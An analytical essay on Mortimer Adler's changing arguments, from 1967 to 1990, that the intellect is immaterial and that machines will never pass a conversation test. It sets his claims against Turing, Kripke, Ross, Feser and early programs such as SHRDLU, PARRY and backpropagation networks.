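# Mortimer Adler's Intellect: Mind Over Matter (1990) and whether computers can think

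## The conversation test Adler set in 1967 and how he revised it in the 1980s

Mortimer Adler (1902–2001) was an American philosopher, best known for the Great Books program he and Robert Hutchins devised at the University of Chicago. In *Intellect: Mind Over Matter* (1990), he argued that human beings have an immaterial power, the intellect, which needs the brain to work but can't be explained by the brain alone. He concluded that machines would probably never converse the way people do. By then he had been writing about that prediction for more than twenty years and had said what he would give up if a machine proved it wrong.

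The prediction came out of an older question about how man differs from everything else on earth. Adler asked it in *The Continuity of Nature* (1966), the first of five public lectures in Chicago, and allowed three possible answers: in degree only, superficially in kind, or radically in kind. He turned the lectures into a book, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). His clearest examples come from a later talk to neurosurgeons, *Minds and Brains* (1982).

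Two things differ in degree when one has more of the same attribute than the other, as with two lines of unequal length. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a rectangle has interior angles and a circle has none. A difference in kind is only superficial if an underlying difference in degree explains it. For example, you can walk on ice but not on water because their molecules move at different speeds. A difference in kind is radical if it comes instead from a factor that only one of the two things has. Adler's example is the difference between plants and the higher animals, on the supposition that only a brain and nervous system can explain what animals do and plants can't.

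Adler thought a radical difference between humans and animals would involve something immaterial, though not all radical differences do, since a brain is as material as a leaf. Every scientist he had read agreed that only humans make sentences, and he took sentence-making as evidence of conceptual thought, the understanding of kinds or classes as such, including things that nobody perceives or could perceive. Humans differ from animals only superficially if a large enough brain is a sufficient condition of conceptual thought, but radically if the brain is merely a necessary condition and an immaterial factor has to supply the rest.

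A reviewer in The New York Review of Books (1968) doubted that Adler had established a real difference in kind, since one can imagine dolphins, or a lost tribe of Neanderthals, with the language of a bright four-year-old. This is a fair criticism of Adler's definitions, but it matters less for his test, which concerns whether matter is enough for conceptual thought, however many species have it.

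### Descartes's challenge

Adler's direct argument that conceptual thought is immaterial starts from the universality of concepts. In *Man and Machine* (1966), the fourth Chicago lecture, he went through it quickly and told his audience that he regarded a different, indirect argument as "the primary one". He said that scientists could understand the indirect argument at once and that it challenged them in their own terms. He thought materialist philosophers were unlikely to take the direct argument seriously unless scientists had first failed repeatedly to meet that challenge.

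The indirect argument comes from the fifth part of Descartes's *Discourse on Method*. Descartes thought that a machine with the organs and outward form of a monkey would be impossible to tell from a monkey, but that people could recognize a machine in human form by its speech. Such a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it could never arrange its speech to reply appropriately to whatever people said in its presence, which even the dullest human being can do. Descartes gave a second test, which Adler set aside as adding nothing.

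Adler turned this into a challenge to neurologists, zoologists and technologists. He thought the neurologists could never settle the matter, because however much they learned about what the brain does during conceptual thought, they would show only that the brain is necessary for it, which everyone already grants.

The zoologists' best hope was John Lilly, who was trying to converse with bottlenose dolphins, which have a ratio of brain weight to body weight close to ours. If Lilly succeeded, Adler would credit dolphins with conceptual thought, but it would remain unclear whether their brains were sufficient for it or an immaterial factor was at work in dolphins as well as in people. If Lilly failed, dolphins might still be capable of conceptual thought, because the failure might be due to the difficulty of talking to another species.

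Chapter 14 of the 1967 book, *The Challenge to the Computer*, follows the lecture almost word for word. In it, Adler specified what the technologists had to build. He excluded every computer that is "completely programmed", because its program fixes what it does. He wanted what he called a robot, which would start with a few fixed connections like those of a newborn child. He called this infant programming, a phrase he credited to the mathematician Alan Turing. The robot would have to learn everything else from experience and teaching, and it would have to be capable of errors that mechanical defects don't wholly explain.

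Adler did not care how the machine managed it. The test requires only simulation, in the sense that an airplane simulates a bird's flight without replicating the way a bird flies. A machine that used ordinary English as people use it would pass, even if it differed from people in many other respects, including not being alive. He also declined to ask whether machines can "think", because the word is so loose that the answer is yes in some senses and no in others. He reasoned that we attribute conceptual thought to people because they speak in sentences, so we would be "equally justified" in attributing it to a learning robot that did the same.

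For Adler, a talking machine would settle what a talking dolphin could not, because people would have built it step by step out of material components. He admitted that the same two readings are logically open, and that one could say the machine, too, has an immaterial factor. But to suppose that something else got in unnoticed is to invoke "ghosts or pixies". So the only serious reading is that matter suffices, for the machine and for us. The direct argument would then have a false conclusion, and its defenders would have to find the mistake.

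The *New York Review* critic thought that an immaterialist could avoid this conclusion by saying that engineers had accidentally found the material conditions under which God gives a thing a rational soul, much as the immaterialist must already believe God does when parents conceive a child. This seems logically right. Parents don't assemble a soul either, so knowing the full list of material parts can't by itself rule one out. The test is decisive only for someone who has rejected this reply, as Adler had in print.

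### What Turing actually proposed

Adler presented Turing as the man who took up Descartes's challenge. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing took as his model a party game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then replaces one of the hidden players. Adler's account is broadly right, except that he has both players trying to deceive the interrogator, unlike Turing's version, where the woman tries to help.

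Turing's forecast was more modest than a reader of Adler would guess. He believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Adler set no time limit and wanted the interrogator reduced to guessing, with a 50 percent chance of being right. But he was not consistent about the threshold. In a lecture at Aspen in August 1967 with the same title as the book, he said that an interrogator would need to be right 85 or 90 percent of the time to show that he wasn't guessing. That is too strict, because 70 right answers in 100 trials are already four standard deviations above chance.

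Adler also told the Aspen audience that, on Turing's account, it was "mathematically demonstrable" that such a machine was possible. Turing gave no such demonstration. He conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments and spent much of his paper answering objections. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, described it as "propaganda" intended to make people take computers seriously.

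Adler also calls the conversational robot a "Turing machine". The term normally means the abstract device that Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules and is the standard mathematical model of a programmed computer. Adler thus gave his robot the name of what he wanted to exclude. The slip reflects a misunderstanding, because Turing never treated learning and programming as opposites. He proposed writing "a programme" that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, so his learning machine is a programmed computer whose program lets it learn.

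### What success and failure would prove

Adler treated materialism and immaterialism as rival hypotheses with opposite predictions about the test, and in the second half of *Man and Machine* he worked out what each side would have to admit. A single success would falsify immaterialism, but no failure could falsify materialism, because a materialist can always blame the technology of the day and ask for another try. Adler appealed to Karl Popper's principle that a hypothesis gains credibility each time it survives a serious attempt to refute it, so each failed machine would make immaterialism more probable, though never certain.

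Adler qualified what could be expected of machines, but he didn't follow this up. He put the human brain at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ neurons and existing machines at about 10³ transistors. Until machines came much closer to the brain's magnitude, he said, it was unreasonable to expect an unprogrammed robot to learn English. By that standard, the failures of the 1960s were no evidence for immaterialism, and failures could count as evidence only once the hardware was large enough for a fair attempt.

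In these lectures Adler did not say outright how he himself would bet. He said that philosophers who hold the immaterialist position "should bet heavily against" a successful machine. Kirkus Reviews thought that he "obviously favors" their side, and his preference is clear. He told the Chicago audience that he did not know how long the wait would be. At Aspen the following summer he was more specific, expecting a decisive answer in "the next fifty or one hundred and fifty years", or between 2017 and 2117.

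Adler argued that if humans differed from animals only in degree, there would be no line between persons and things, and no principled objection to treating supposedly inferior people as we treat livestock. A superficial difference in kind would leave a weaker line. In the final pair of broadcasts, *The Difference It Makes* (1966), he discussed philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars and Michael Scriven, whose criteria would count a robot capable of meaningful discourse as a person. Adler also required free choice for personhood in the full sense. He held that moral responsibility depends on free choice and that a purely material being cannot have it.

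In the second of those broadcasts, Adler also listed four Christian doctrines that would lose their philosophical support if a machine passed: that man alone is made in God's image, that God specially creates each human being, that the soul can outlive the body, and that people freely choose between good and evil. If machines repeatedly failed, in his view, evolution by natural causes could not explain where human beings came from. The *New York Review* critic found some of this "extravagant", and remarked that if a conversational machine responded to praise and blame as people do, it would be worth reminding it of its duties.

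### The 1982 lectures

Adler returned to the test in April 1982, when he gave the Harvey Cushing Oration, *Minds and Brains*, to the American Association of Neurological Surgeons. Five days later he discussed it again at Notre Dame in the Maritain Lecture, *Angelism and Politics* (1982). He now had an argument for why machines would fail, and he gave his own prediction, telling the surgeons "I am betting" that no machine would ever pass.

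Adler argues that human beings and the higher mammals are born with two kinds of endowment. One consists of preformed responses to definite stimuli, such as reflexes and instincts. Insects have a great many of these and humans very few. The other consists of abilities that are indeterminate at birth and then shaped by learning, such as an infant's ability to pick up any language. Machines, in his view, have only preformed responses. If engineers give a machine responses to N questions, however large N is, the interrogator can always ask question N + 1. The human behind the screen will answer it and the machine will not, so the interrogator will know which is which.

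This argument is sound in practice against a machine that literally stores its answers. A typewriter with 50 keys can produce about 10³⁴⁰ different strings of 200 characters, and nobody could prepare a reply to each. But even an ordinary program uses rules instead of a list of answers, and a finite rule can cover an unlimited number of cases. A program that adds two numbers, for example, will give the right sum for pairs that nobody entered in advance. Adler infers that a program can answer only finitely many questions because it is finite, but that doesn't follow.

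The argument does not work against a machine that learns, and Adler more or less says so. He told the surgeons that a machine would need the second kind of endowment to pass, and at Notre Dame he allowed that engineers might someday provide it. In his 1967 chapter, he had thought only learning machines worth discussing. He had since changed what he meant by "infant programming." In 1967 the term meant the small amount of programming that a learning machine starts with, but in the Maritain Lecture it means a stock of preformed responses, which describes the fully programmed computer he had earlier excluded from the test.

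Adler's argument therefore depends on his bet that nobody will build a machine that can learn as humans do. He told the surgeons that no computer yet had the second kind of endowment, although his own 1967 chapter had mentioned machines that simulated trial-and-error learning. For support he quoted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim in *What Computers Can't Do* that "non-programmable human capacities are involved in all forms of intelligent behavior". But Dreyfus based his case largely on the role of a living body in intelligence, which doesn't support the idea of an immaterial intellect. A machine may also be able to acquire through training a capacity that nobody can write out as a program. Adler himself called this only "highly unlikely", and said repeated trials would show whether it "borders on the impossible".

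Adler also made his most explicit promise to the surgeons. If a machine that could learn passed Turing's test, he would concede that machines can think the way human beings do and that physical processes can adequately explain conceptual thought.

That is hard to reconcile with the end of the same oration. Adler says there that machines at their best may simulate human thought, but because they are "clearly not living, conscious organisms" the simulation is "never more than a counterfeit". In his view, the machine does not experience the thought and is not aware of thinking it. If that is so, passing the test would show only that the counterfeit was very good, and he would have nothing to concede.

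The reasons Adler gives apply to machines that learn, the subject of his promise, as much as to the "programmed machines" in his closing remark. A learning machine made of transistors is no more alive than any other, and if a lack of life or consciousness disqualifies one, it disqualifies both. In 1967 he had treated the fact that machines are not alive as irrelevant to the test, and the brain's chemistry as a problem only for people who wanted to replicate the brain. In the oration he says that without "wet computers", machines with some analogue of that chemistry, no machine will ever think as humans do.

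In his Notre Dame lecture, Adler gave a separate argument for his claim that machines only counterfeit thought. More careful materialists admit that we need two languages to describe human thought, one for brain processes and one for what the thinker experiences. Adler says the language of the outside observer is enough for a computer, because the computer experiences nothing. But this assumes that a machine that conversed like a person would have no experiences, which is part of what is in dispute. He still ended the lecture by saying that the ultimate success of machines would support the materialist.

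### The 1985 essay

Three years later, Adler wrote *Computers and Robots* (1985), an essay for a general audience in Britannica's *Viewpoint* series. He began by welcoming computers as a release from drudgery, writing that "Whatever a machine can do, a machine should do." But he saw a threat in the artificial-intelligence machine, which he called a by-product of the technology. If such a machine matched human thought, he argued, people could no longer claim rights that belong to them alone as persons, and the belief shared by Judaism, Christianity and Islam that man is the image of God would become "highly questionable". He had described the same stakes in 1967, but now he described the research itself as a threat to human dignity. In the 1960s he had told his Aspen audience how excited he was that an answer was coming.

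Adler still sees the conversation test as the only way to settle the matter, and he gives a shorter argument for why machines will fail it. He says the turns of a long conversation are unpredictable, and "what is unpredictable cannot be programmed". Adding randomness doesn't help, he argues, because the programmer also sets its degree and character.

But a programmer doesn't have to predict the conversation. A chess programmer doesn't know which games the program will play, and only has to give it a way to choose a move in any position that comes up. Adler himself included chess-playing machines in his 1967 list of achievements. Conversation is much less orderly than chess, and in 1985 no one knew how to write rules for it. That was a good reason to expect rule-writing to fail, but not to conclude that a machine couldn't learn to converse from examples and correction, since nobody would then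 write the replies, or the rules for them, in advance. Turing had remarked in 1950 that a learning machine's teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

Adler had understood this in the 1967 chapter, where he considered critics who held that programming a computer to use ordinary English is inherently impossible. He wrote that they might well be right, but told his readers to ignore them because the machine that mattered would be one "able to learn English and learn how to use it conversationally".

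## The 1990 case that the intellect is immaterial

Adler says he wrote *Intellect: Mind Over Matter* to defend the immateriality of the intellect against the materialism he finds in neurology, psychology and computer science, and to restore an ancient and medieval psychology that he thinks modern writers have forgotten. That psychology treats sense and intellect as separate powers. Sense includes perception, memory and imagination, which animals also have, while intellect is the power to conceive, judge and reason. Adler says that "intellect" had a precise meaning for philosophers until the seventeenth century, when "mind" began to replace it, and that psychologists later wrote of "intelligence" instead. Despite the book's broad title, he claims only that the intellect is not the power of a bodily organ, and he does not argue for God, angels or ghosts. He uses "immaterial" to mean only "not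 material", because we have no experience of spirits that could give the word a positive sense.

### Perceptual and conceptual thought

Adler accepts that experimenters can train a rat to react one way to triangles and another way to circles, even when the triangles differ from one another. He calls this perceptual abstraction, a learned disposition to react alike to similar things the animal perceives. He thinks the rat has only one of the abilities that come with the concept of a triangle, though some psychologists conclude that it has the concept itself. A person who has the concept can also say what a triangle is when none is in sight, and can form concepts of things that nobody could ever perceive. Adler quotes the philosopher Peter Geach, who remarked that training dogs to "recognize" triangles is no guide to teaching geometry.

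Adler takes another contrast from the neurologist Karl Lashley. We recognize the letter A in many different shapes, and perceptual abstraction can account for that because the shapes look alike. But we also recognize when an English sentence and a German one mean the same thing, even though they need not look or sound alike.

Adler's best example is a child who hears the word "kindergarten" and asks what it means. Someone answers that it's a place where children play together and learn, and the child can now use the word without having seen a kindergarten. Experimenters had taught chimpanzees several hundred symbols, but according to Adler the chimpanzees used them only for things they had perceived. None had learned a symbol from a description, and he predicted that none ever would.

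An empiricist could reply that the child already knew "place", "children" and "play" from experience, and just put them together. Adler himself says that children learn their first words with the objects in front of them. Still, the rat experiments don't explain the ability to combine general words to think of something new. Adler admits that this ability doesn't settle his question, because a bigger and more complex brain might explain it.

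### Between dualism and identity

In chapter 4, Adler first rejects two extreme views of mind and brain. One is the view of Plato and Descartes that a person consists of two separate things, which Adler compares to a rower and his boat. He objects that tiredness and drugs make us unconscious, brain injuries cause mental disabilities, and surgeons can produce conscious experiences by stimulating the brain electrically, none of which should happen if the mind were wholly independent of the brain.

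But Descartes thought that mind and body act on each other, so he would expect a blow to the head to affect the mind. Such evidence refutes only a more extreme dualism than his. Adler's other complaint, that nobody can explain how two such different substances could interact, is a better objection to Descartes.

The view at the other extreme is that the mind simply is the brain. Adler says this would make "mind" and "brain" synonyms, and he imagines an operation to show that they aren't. A surgeon looks at the visual area of a conscious patient's brain and dictates a description of it, while the patient dictates a description of the room. The surgeon's description will be full of words for physical things in the brain and the patient's full of words for what he sees, so neither can replace the other.

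This doesn't refute identity, because two descriptions can differ in meaning and still apply to one thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" aren't synonyms, but both refer to Venus. The operation rules out only the kind of materialism that seeks to do without mental language altogether. Adler allows that mind and brain may be a single thing with two aspects, like butter that has melted into toast and can still be tasted separately. An identity theorist who accepts this can go on to the next stage of the argument as what Adler calls a moderate materialist.

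Moderate materialism holds that mental and physical descriptions differ but the brain is sufficient for all thought. Adler's own view, moderate immaterialism, holds that the brain is sufficient for some sensory experience but only necessary for conceptual thought, which also needs an immaterial factor. If Adler's view is right, humans differ radically from animals, and he says this would be the only break in the continuity of nature. He hesitates to give any example of a radical difference among lifeless things or nonhuman living things because he expects that someone could find an underlying difference of degree.

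### The direct argument

Adler says that Aristotle and Aquinas never state his argument in this form, although its main tenets are in their work. It goes as follows:

1. The concepts by which we understand kinds or classes are universal.
2. Whatever exists materially is individual.
3. Therefore concepts do not exist materially, and they are not acts of a bodily organ such as the brain.
4. Concepts are acts of our power of conceptual thought, so that power is immaterial, and the brain is not sufficient for it.

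Adler supports the first premise with the meaning of common nouns. "Fido" names one animal, but "dog" applies to a dog of any breed, size or color, and he thinks it can do so only because we have a concept of the class. For the second premise he appeals to experience. Everything we see or imagine is a particular thing, and nobody has ever found a physical object that was universal.

Any triangle you draw or picture in your head has sides of definite lengths. If they are all equal, they can't also be unequal. Yet you can understand what all triangles have in common, such as having three sides and no diagonals, including triangles that don't resemble the one you drew or pictured. Adler infers that what you understand this with can't be a state of the brain, because a brain state would be an individual thing, like the drawing.

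Adler concludes that we can't think conceptually without our brains, but that we don't think with them. We see with the eye and brain together, so they are the organ of vision. The brain is not the organ of thought in that way. Adler calls it an "intellect-support organ", which provides the perceptions, memories and images that the intellect needs, much as a lamp provides the light someone needs to read at night but doesn't do the reading.

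### Three objections that Adler answers

Chapter 5 begins with three objections. One is that brain injuries can destroy understanding just as they can destroy sight, so both seem to be functions of the brain. Adler correctly replies, following Aquinas, that the injuries show that the brain is necessary for conceptual thought, not that it is sufficient. Similarly, a radio with a broken part goes silent even though the broadcast comes from somewhere else. But a dualist could give the same reply to Adler's own use of brain injuries against dualism in the previous chapter.

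The clinical case that interests Adler most fits either theory. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a patient who could describe a rose vividly but didn't recognize it until he smelled it. Perhaps, as Adler would say, the patient's intellect was intact but no longer received information from his eyes. Or perhaps the damage cut one part of the brain off from another part that does the understanding.

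Another objection is that infants don't speak in sentences until their brains have grown to a certain size, which suggests that conceptual thought appears once there is enough brain. Adler again replies, correctly, that this shows only that the brain is necessary for conceptual thought, not that it is sufficient. He can explain the delay by saying that perception and memory have to mature before the intellect has anything to work on. But the materialist can explain the same delay without an immaterial intellect, so Adler still needs a separate reason to believe in one.

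The objection from pattern recognition is harder to answer. Rats and some machines can tell triangles from circles, so they seem to grasp classes, yet nobody thinks they have an immaterial power. Adler replies that the rat only treats several shapes as equivalent cues for food. In his view, it doesn't recognize any of them as a triangle or understand triangularity when no triangles are around.

That may well be true of rats, but it shows only that conceptual thought includes abilities that perceptual abstraction lacks, not that a material thing couldn't have those abilities. Adler defines both concepts and perceptual abstractions as acquired dispositions, and he accepts that a brain is enough for the rat's dispositions. His only reason for thinking that a brain isn't enough for ours is the direct argument.

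### The content objection

The printed word "dog" is one patch of ink with a definite size and place, but it stands for all dogs. So a thing can be individual in its existence and universal in what it signifies. Adler says that concepts are "universal in their signification", but his second premise is about how material things exist. A brain state could exist as an individual thing and still signify something universal, as the printed word does, so his conclusion doesn't follow from his premises.

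Critics have raised this objection against Aquinas too. O'Callaghan (2015), in *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents*, traces it to a 1987 article by Joseph Novak, three years before Adler's book, and to Robert Pasnau. Pasnau later gave the name "content fallacy" to the mistake of treating a feature of what a thought is about as a feature of the thought itself. O'Callaghan gives the example that a painting of a pipe doesn't smoke, even though the pipe does.

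Adler's second premise also has a problem, because he adds that "whatever has individuality exists materially". A person's thought about triangles today is a different act from the same person's thought yesterday, and both differ from anyone else's. O'Callaghan makes a similar point about thinking of dogs. If everything individual is material, then these acts are material, and so is each person's intellect. Adler could withdraw the remark, since the direct argument doesn't need it. But he would then have to accept that immaterial acts can be individual and still have universal meaning, and explain why material acts can't.

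Adler's best reply starts from his claim that common names get their meanings from concepts. A printed word means dogs only because people use it that way, whereas a concept doesn't need anyone to give it a meaning. This difference is real, and it weakens the analogy with the printed word. But it doesn't show that only something immaterial can have a meaning of its own, and the chapter contains no other argument for that.

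Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, tries to supply what is missing. He argues that a thought about circles applies to every circle, just as the universal circle does, so Aquinas isn't simply transferring a property from the object of thought to the thought. If universality makes the universal circle immaterial, it makes the thought immaterial too. A circular pattern in the brain would be just one more circle, with its own size and position.

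Feser's argument is valid, but "applies to every circle" is also true of the printed word "circle", which is material. He needs to show that no physical thing could apply to every circle in its own right. One of his arguments, taken from the philosopher John Haldane, is that every triangle is also a trilateral, a three-sided figure, so whatever triangles cause in the brain, trilaterals cause too. The cause therefore can't determine which of the two concepts a brain state is. This is a good objection to a theory that explains concepts only by their outside causes. But one physical process might count corners and another count sides, and a materialist could tell the concepts apart by that internal difference.

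Haldane's own repair is to deny that a thought differs from its content. O'Callaghan replies that the content of the concept "dog" includes being able to bark, so on this view the thought should be able to bark too. He instead defends Aquinas by arguing that the critics misread him. For Aquinas, we first understand the nature of material things, not an immaterial universal. Adler can't use this defense, because he speaks of "universal objects of conceptual thought". O'Callaghan also says that the sense of "immaterial" in the disputed passage of Aquinas is no use against modern physicalism, which is what Adler wanted it for.

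### Ross's argument from addition

A different argument avoids the content objection. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues that some thinking has a definite form that no physical process can have. His main examples come from arithmetic and logic, and he builds on a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke about a made-up operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

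A calculator that has only handled numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both addition and quus. Testing it on larger numbers doesn't settle which operation it performs, because we can define another one that differs from addition only in cases the machine will wear out before reaching. Ross concludes that nothing physical about the machine makes it add rather than perform one of these other operations, and that it only simulates addition. But he holds that people really do add. To deny that we can, you must have a definite idea of addition, and Ross thinks that having this idea already takes the kind of thinking you are denying. He infers that this thinking can't be wholly physical, though it may have a physical medium.

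Ross claims that the thinking itself has the form of addition, so he isn't confusing a thought with what it is about. But Kripke raised the same puzzle about people, since everything you have ever said, pictured or felt while adding also fits some other operation. Feser answers that sensations and mental images are bodily in this tradition, so we shouldn't expect them to determine which operation you are performing, and that the intellect is something else. He doesn't explain, though, what about an immaterial intellect makes it add. A materialist can also agree that people add and say that calculators do too, as long as there is a physical account of what counts as a malfunction. Kripke thought there was no such account without the designer's intentions, and philosophers still disagree about this.

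Adler could not simply adopt Ross's argument in place of his own, because he had promised to let a conversation decide the question. If Ross is right, no series of correct answers could show that a machine really adds, and presumably no conversation could show that a machine reasons.

The distinction between perceptual and conceptual thought survives, and a materialist still has to explain how a physical state can stand for a whole class, including members that nobody has perceived. Comparing the state to a printed word is not enough, because words depend on people who already understand them. Adler notes that the distinction stays the same whichever of the two moderate theories is true. We therefore can't use it to decide between them.

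Adler ends chapter 4 by calling his position "demonstrably true". Just before that, he grants that moderate materialism and moderate immaterialism could both be false. That could happen if the brain isn't sufficient for thought but the missing factor is physical. Feser discusses Brian Leftow's suggestion of this kind, that what a thought is about might depend on both the brain and its physical surroundings. Feser rejects it, arguing that adding more physical facts doesn't solve the quus problem.

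Saying that two theories could both be false doesn't strictly contradict saying that one of them has been proved. But in the next chapter Adler explains that by the first he meant to admit that his argument "may have flaws in it". If so, he should not have called its conclusion demonstrably true.

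## What the 1990 book says about computers and what had changed since 1967

In chapter 5, "Artificial Intelligence and the Human Intellect", Adler returns to the conversation test and admits that his argument may be flawed. If it is sound, he says, we will always be able to tell a machine's performance from a human's. If it isn't, someone may be able to build a machine that does everything the human mind can do, which would prove him wrong.

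### What machines can and can't do

Adler says that the computers of his day play chess, solve problems, learn and make decisions, and that they can carry out "all forms of logical reasoning", often better than people. Since no animal can do these things at all, he thinks computers and animals differ "clearly in kind". He also sees no reason why future machines shouldn't have more components and connections than the brain.

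When Adler writes early in the chapter that AI machines "will then be as intellectually competent as we are", he is describing what materialists expect once the hardware is advanced enough, a view he doesn't share.

Adler says machines lack flights of fancy, insights that no logical thought leads up to, and "innovative yet nonrational leaps of the mind". This is an odd distinction for him to make, because his direct argument depends on the universality of concepts, and a routine proof about triangles uses universal concepts as much as a flash of insight does. He also counts reasoning among the powers of the intellect. If a machine with no intellect can reach the right conclusions in every form of logical reasoning, he needs to explain why it couldn't also find the right words in a conversation. Ross, by contrast, used logic and arithmetic as his main examples of what no physical process can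 do.

Adler holds that general terms get their significance from universal concepts, which need an immaterial factor. That might show that a machine couldn't mean anything by "dog", but not that it couldn't use the word correctly, which is all the test checks. So his forecast doesn't follow from the direct argument, even if that argument is sound.

### The test and the forecast

After describing Turing's game, Adler offers a simpler version. A questioner has two long conversations in print, one with a human being and one with a machine, each hidden behind a screen. If the questioner can't tell which is which, the machine passes.

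A single pair of conversations would prove little, because a judge who was only guessing would be right half the time. Ten judges who were guessing would all be right only about once in a thousand trials, so a serious test needs many judges or many rounds. Adler doesn't say how many, or how long a "lengthy" conversation should be.

Adler is also inconsistent about what the machine must do. He says he would be "quite satisfied" with conversation as the test, but elsewhere in the chapter he writes of machines that do "everything the human mind can do" or "simulate every aspect of human behavior". A machine could converse well without doing either. His promise to concede mentions only conversation. If technologists build a machine that can converse with a human being, he writes, "I, too, would admit error in the arguments I have so far advanced."

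Adler considers it "highly improbable" that anyone will build such a machine, but adds that this "does not mean impossible". This fits what he says earlier in the chapter, where he holds that success is impossible if his argument is right but allows some chance that it is wrong.

Adler was less cautious on television, in his interview with William F. Buckley on *Firing Line* (1990). He asked Buckley to imagine a two-month sea voyage, talking for two hours a day with whoever was in the next deck chair. The two would have a screen between them and communicate by printout. That makes about 120 hours of conversation, compared with the five minutes in Turing's forecast. Adler called a successful machine "impossible" and thought he would always be able to tell it from a person. He said he would "tear it all up" if the odds ever came to fifty-fifty.

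Adler's reason was that nobody can predict the turns such a conversation will take, so nobody can program them. Buckley asked whether a brain without an immaterial intellect might also give responses too varied for anyone to program. Adler answered that a brain alone would have no universal concepts. This repeats his direct argument and does not answer Buckley's point. A purely physical speaker could be just as unpredictable, so unpredictability is not evidence of an immaterial intellect.

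In the book, Adler makes the same point more generally when he writes that "everything programmed is predictable." This is false, because Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict, for every program, whether it will ever finish. But Adler then says that the machine must be able to learn, and he returns to the 1967 meaning of "infant programming". He adds that if we want to call a child's inborn ability to learn a kind of programming, then a successful machine would need programming of that kind. This allows for a program that learns, as Turing had proposed.

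### What Adler kept from 1967

Adler reused much of the chapter's text from earlier work. He took the passage on how loosely people use the word "think" almost word for word from his 1967 chapter, changing "robot" to "AI machine". He did the same with the description of the challenge as "very precise" and with the comparison of airplanes with birds, which is now in a footnote. The three objections and replies that open the chapter go back to the Chicago lecture *Man and Machine*, where Adler gave them in a different order.

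Adler did not add the objections that critics had made since 1967, including two versions of the content objection that chapter 5 leaves unanswered. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper she wrote at the RAND Corporation, replied that a brain can think about universals using individual brain states, just as people speak using individual utterances of words. A critic joked in The New York Review of Books that a lock must need an immaterial factor too, since it is an individual thing but can secure a door on any number of occasions.

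| | 1966–67 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading argument | The conversation test, which he calls "the primary one" | The direct argument; the test is for readers whom it doesn't persuade |
| Forecast | A decisive answer in 50 to 150 years; no outright bet | "Highly improbable" in the book, "impossible" on television |
| What success would prove | Matter is sufficient for conceptual thought, and the direct argument has a false conclusion | The same, "beyond all reasonable doubt" |
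| Role of programming | He excludes fully programmed computers and wants a robot that learns | The same, with the added argument that programs are predictable |
| Lack of life or consciousness | Not being alive doesn't matter | Not being alive and having no moods don't matter; he expects machines to have no consciousness |
| Definition of thinking | Unnecessary, and perhaps impossible to agree on | Necessary, and possible to agree on |

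Adler's two statements about a definition have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. In 1967 he wrote that the test does not require general acceptance of a definition of human thinking, which might never be possible. In 1990 he wrote that "it is only necessary to do what is possible", namely to gain that acceptance. This looks more like an editing mistake than a change of mind, because he never gives the definition and immediately proposes conversation as the test, as he had before.

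The change in Adler's leading argument matters more. In the 1960s he offered the test as a question that both sides could leave to the engineers, but by 1990 he had already argued at length for one answer. In the 1990 book, however, he drops his 1982 claim that a machine without life or consciousness can only produce a counterfeit of thought, which would have made his promise empty. He also drops the "ghosts or pixies" passage and simply says that no immaterial factor enters into the machine's construction.

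In chapter 3, Adler says that the evidence of the previous twenty years has given him "stronger reasons now" for thinking that humans differ radically from animals. The evidence he discusses is about chimpanzees and laboratory animals. But he had said in 1967 that research on animals could never settle whether the difference was radical. The chimpanzee experiments may have strengthened his case that only humans think conceptually, but they gave him no new evidence about whether a machine could.

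In his review for Catholic Answers, *Do Brains Equal Intellect?*, Mark Brumley accurately described the book as restating and updating Adler's 1967 arguments. Neither he nor Publishers Weekly (1990) discussed what Adler says about machines.

### The computers and research he left out

Adler did not update his account of computers enough for the 1990 book. He puts the number of transistors in the largest computer so far at "10³ or 10⁴ at the most". His 1967 figure of 10³ was already far too low, since the Control Data 6600, a supercomputer of 1964, had about 400,000. By 1989, Intel was selling the 80486, a single chip with about 1.2 million. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 could have two gigabytes of memory, which takes about 17 billion transistors at one per bit. That is roughly a sixth of the 10¹¹ cells that Adler counts in the brain.

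The Cray-2 wasn't necessarily close to ready for the test, because a transistor does much less than a neuron, which can have thousands of connections, and most of its 17 billion transistors only stored data. But in the 1990 chapter, Adler repeats the comparison with the brain and leaves out his 1966 warning that machines so much smaller than the brain couldn't be expected to learn English. By his own figures, the warning still applied to every machine built by 1990.

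The notes to Adler's 1967 chapter cite dozens of writers on computers, including Marvin Minsky, John von Neumann and Hilary Putnam. The only authorities on machine thought in chapter 5 of the 1990 book are Turing and the physicist and philosopher Stanley Jaki. Adler cites Jaki's *Brain, Mind, and Computers* (1969) for the case against Turing. He also mentions Minsky's *The Society of Mind* in the prologue, but only to complain that a book with "mind" in its title is entirely about mechanical structures and processes.

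Adler leaves out research on programs that conversed. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, which answered questions and followed instructions in English about a simulated table of blocks. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues tested PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients told them apart 48 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing and so meets Adler's standard for success. PARRY wouldn't have met his other conditions, since it followed prepared rules and a paranoid patient can plausibly dodge a question. But the test showed that a chance-level score means little unless the conversation is long and can turn to any subject.

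The learning networks of the 1980s were closer to what he had asked for. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between a network's many simple units, so nobody has to write down the rules the network ends up following. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized one such procedure, backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error in the output and adjusts that connection to reduce the error.

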